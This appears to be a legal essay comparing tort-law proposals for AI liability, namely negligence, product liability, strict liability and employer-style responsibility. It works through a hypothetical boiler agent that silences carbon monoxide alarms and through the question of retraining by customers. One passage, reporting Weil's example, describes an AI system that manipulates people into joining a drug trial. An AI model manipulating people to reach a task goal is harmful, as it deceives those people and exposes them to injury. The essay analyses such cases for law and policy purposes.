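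In most states, then, product liability gives roughly the same results as negligence and leaves the victims to bear the $0.8 million. Sharkey acknowledges this similarity, which is the proposal's main weakness for anyone who hopes it will compensate the victims of careful developers. As in the ChatGPT lawsuits, the tenants would not need to show that anyone planned the habit.

Sharkey has since co-written *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026), which proposes different approaches for different AI harms. According to Ramakrishnan, these range from strict liability and product liability to negligence and no liability at all. For Abraham and Sharkey, "the critical question" is whether tort law can handle so much variety in what looks like one subject. A single boiler agent could raise this problem if it injured one tenant and insulted another.

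### A warranty of safe performance

Under Geistfeld's rule, a product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. The rule works like a guarantee, but unlike an ordinary contract warranty, it would not depend on who bought the product, and the seller could not cancel it with a disclaimer. The injured neighbor might therefore be able to rely on it as well.

A court would look at what the agent did. People expect a boiler controller to leave carbon monoxide alarms on, so the agent malfunctioned. It wouldn't matter whether anyone designed that behavior or whether the developer ran the test. The developer would pay for the remaining $0.8 million of harm, unless an adequate warning had changed what people expected.

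It is unclear whose expectations the warning has to change. Suppose page 40 of the manual says that the agent may occasionally override an alarm. The landlord has been warned, but the tenants and the neighbor have never seen the manual. If their expectations count, the warning does little to reduce the developer's liability. If only the landlord's expectations count, the tenants and the neighbor who breathe the gas lose their protection because of a warning given only to the landlord.

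Ramakrishnan's proposal, by comparison, would let a jury infer carelessness from a malfunction. Suppose 1,000 developers have agents like this one, and 900 of them run the test. About 18 of the 900 will release an agent with the habit, as will about 10 of the 100 that skip the test. An agent is five times as likely to have the habit if its developer was careless, yet most of the agents that have it come from careful developers. Those 18 developers could defend themselves under Ramakrishnan's rule by producing their test records, whereas under Geistfeld's all 28 would pay unless they had given an adequate warning.

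### Dynamite, tigers and frontier AI

Weil would impose strict liability on frontier AI development, as the law does on blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* supports strict liability because AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. A developer who told the court that training had found the alarm habit would therefore be helping the tenants' case.

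Weil's main reason is that developers know more about their models than courts or regulators do, and should have a financial reason to use that knowledge. Suppose the boiler company's engineers think of a second test, which costs $300,000 and would find half of the habits that the first one misses. It is worth

0.02 × 0.5 × ($40m − $2m) = $380,000

so a developer that had to pay for the remaining harm would run it. Under negligence, a developer that had already run the industry's usual test might not bother, because the tenants' lawyers would be unlikely to learn that a second test was possible.

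Present law probably does not go this far. Under the *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and creates a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues that frontier training is plainly uncommon because it requires enormous computing resources, and treats the size of the risk as the key issue. But a boiler agent that thousands of landlords use looks fairly common. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to people who sell them. A gun shop, for example, is not strictly liable for shootings.

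Another objection is that strict liability would make developers too cautious about giving useful answers. If a chatbot's developer had to pay whenever a user misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it might train the chatbot to say very little about medicine. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan convincingly replies that a general subsidy would not help much, because the developer could collect it and still withhold the risky answer.

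Insurance also complicates Weil's case. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance. If the boiler company insures against the same injuries and raises its prices to cover the premium, the public pays for some of the coverage twice. The second test is worth only $80,000 more than it costs. If the duplicate insurance costs more than that, strict liability leaves the public worse off overall, even though the gas injures fewer people. Health insurers can sometimes recover what they paid from whoever caused an injury, which should reduce the duplication, but recovery also costs money.

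### The agent as an employee

An employer usually has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, use this comparison to argue that the people and companies behind an AI program should be responsible for it. Their central principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with a machine. The standard might be reasonable care, strict liability, or the especially high care that a trustee owes, depending on the program's role. They do not propose that every developer should be strictly liable as if it were the program's employer.

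If the landlord had employed a caretaker who carelessly silenced the alarm, the landlord would have had to pay, so on Ayres and Balkin's principle the landlord should also pay when the agent does it. Ayres and Balkin would judge the developer's design and training by a risk-utility test, and in their discussion of defamation they say that developers should choose training data carefully, test thoroughly and keep their systems up to date. The tenants could therefore sue a developer that had not run the test. If the developer had been careful, the landlord would probably bear the remaining $0.8 million, a result that none of the other four rules is designed to produce.

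The agent's lack of intentions would not matter under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, because the law would presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) likewise argues that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the system a legal person.

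One objection is that the landlord knows much less about the agent than its developer does. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, rejects the comparison with a human agent and would shield end users from negligence claims but leave them liable for reckless or intentional wrongs. Pearson's example is an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a scandalous falsehood that an AI system made up. That protection makes sense for the blogger, but a landlord who lets software control a carbon monoxide alarm has a weaker claim to it, because connecting the alarm to a separate circuit requires no knowledge of AI.

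### When nobody knows the numbers

Real developers seldom have figures as neat as these. A court can often manage without them, because it only has to decide whether the test was worth its cost. If p is the chance that the agent has the habit, the test is worth running when

p × 0.8 × $38m > $1m

which means when p is more than about 3.3%, or one in 30. If one expert puts the chance at 5% and another puts it at 20%, they disagree about the risk but must agree that the developer should have tested.

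The calculation gives no clear answer if honest estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 20%. A court would then probably consider what other developers do, which is poor guidance in a new industry. It might also ask whether the developer could have narrowed the range. If $50,000 of simulations would have shown whether the risk was nearer 0.1% or 20%, failing to run them could itself be careless.

Uncertainty tends to hurt whoever has the burden of proof. In an ordinary negligence case, the tenants have that burden. The European Union's new presumptions can shift some of it to the developer. Under Weil's rule, the court doesn't have to estimate the risk, because the developer pays for whatever harm occurs. The developer and its insurer still have to estimate the risk beforehand, and may do so badly.

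Sharkey sees uncertainty as a reason to rely on lawsuits until regulators know enough to act. When energy companies began fracking (cracking rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas), nobody knew enough about the danger to groundwater to write good rules. Lawsuits can bring out such information, but usually somebody has to be hurt before there is a lawsuit.

### When the developer cannot pay

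A company can't lose more than it owns, so a small developer may ignore part of a large risk. Suppose the boiler company is worth $13 million, has no insurance, and would face the whole $40 million of harm at once. Under strict liability, skipping the test costs it an average of 0.1 × $13 million, or $1.3 million. Running the test costs $1.42 million, which is $1.16 million for testing and fixing plus 0.02 × $13 million for the habits the test misses, so the company saves money by skipping it.

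Under negligence, a company that runs the test owes nothing for the habits the test misses. Testing then costs only $1.16 million, so the company runs the test. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about AI disasters costing trillions of dollars, which could bankrupt even the richest developers. But in the boiler case, negligence has this advantage only if the developer is worth between $11.6 million and $14.5 million. A poorer developer would skip the test under either rule, and a richer one would run it.

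According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes two remedies. Developers would have to buy liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, and courts would award punitive damages for risks that nobody could insure. An insurer that might have to pay $40 million would have good reason to insist on a $1 million test.

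Punitive damages would apply to near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system has trouble recruiting volunteers for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the larger disaster that such a system might have caused.

The amount a court must add to the damages depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, and the developer and its insurer can pay at most $50 million in any one case. If there are 100 near misses for every disaster, a court can add $10 million to the damages for each one, and the developer will face the full cost of the risk. If there are only 10, the court would have to add $100 million each time, which is more than the developer and its insurer can pay. Weil accepts this limit. He also accepts that courts would have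 to estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened, and he wants researchers to develop methods for doing so.

### When a customer has retrained the agent

Suppose instead that the agent did not silence alarms when the developer sold it. A large landlord then fine-tuned it on maintenance records so that tenants would complain less about the cold, and the agent began silencing alarms. Both companies could make the found-behavior argument, because the landlord never asked the agent to silence alarms and the developer had never seen this version.

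Ramakrishnan considers a university that carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the university may have to pay, but Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should not, unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Strict liability would discourage developers from sharing their models for useful work like this. Weil thinks the developer of a model with published weights could plausibly be liable even if someone else had modified it.

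Sharkey finds a middle course in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a US Supreme Court case about equipment such as turbines. The manufacturers had sold the equipment as bare metal, and other companies' asbestos parts later went into it. The Court held, six to three, that the equipment makers could have a duty to warn of the danger because they were often in a better position to do so than the parts makers. The dissenters thought the parts makers understood the risks of their own products best. Sharkey notes that both sides were looking for the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply.

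In the boiler case, only the landlord knows which records it used, and only the developer knows that an earlier model ignored alarms. The developer could have told customers, at almost no cost, to check the alarms again after any retraining. If the developer did tell them and the landlord ignored the advice, the landlord should pay. If the developer kept the earlier results to itself, it should pay at least a share.

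Ayres and Balkin would also divide responsibility by role, with separate duties for the company that trains the original model, the one that fine-tunes it and the one that offers it to users. The developer's share should depend partly on how the fine-tuning was done. If the landlord downloaded the weights and fine-tuned the model on its own computers, the developer had no chance to inspect the result. But some developers sell fine-tuning on their own servers, and they can test each customer's version before it controls a boiler.
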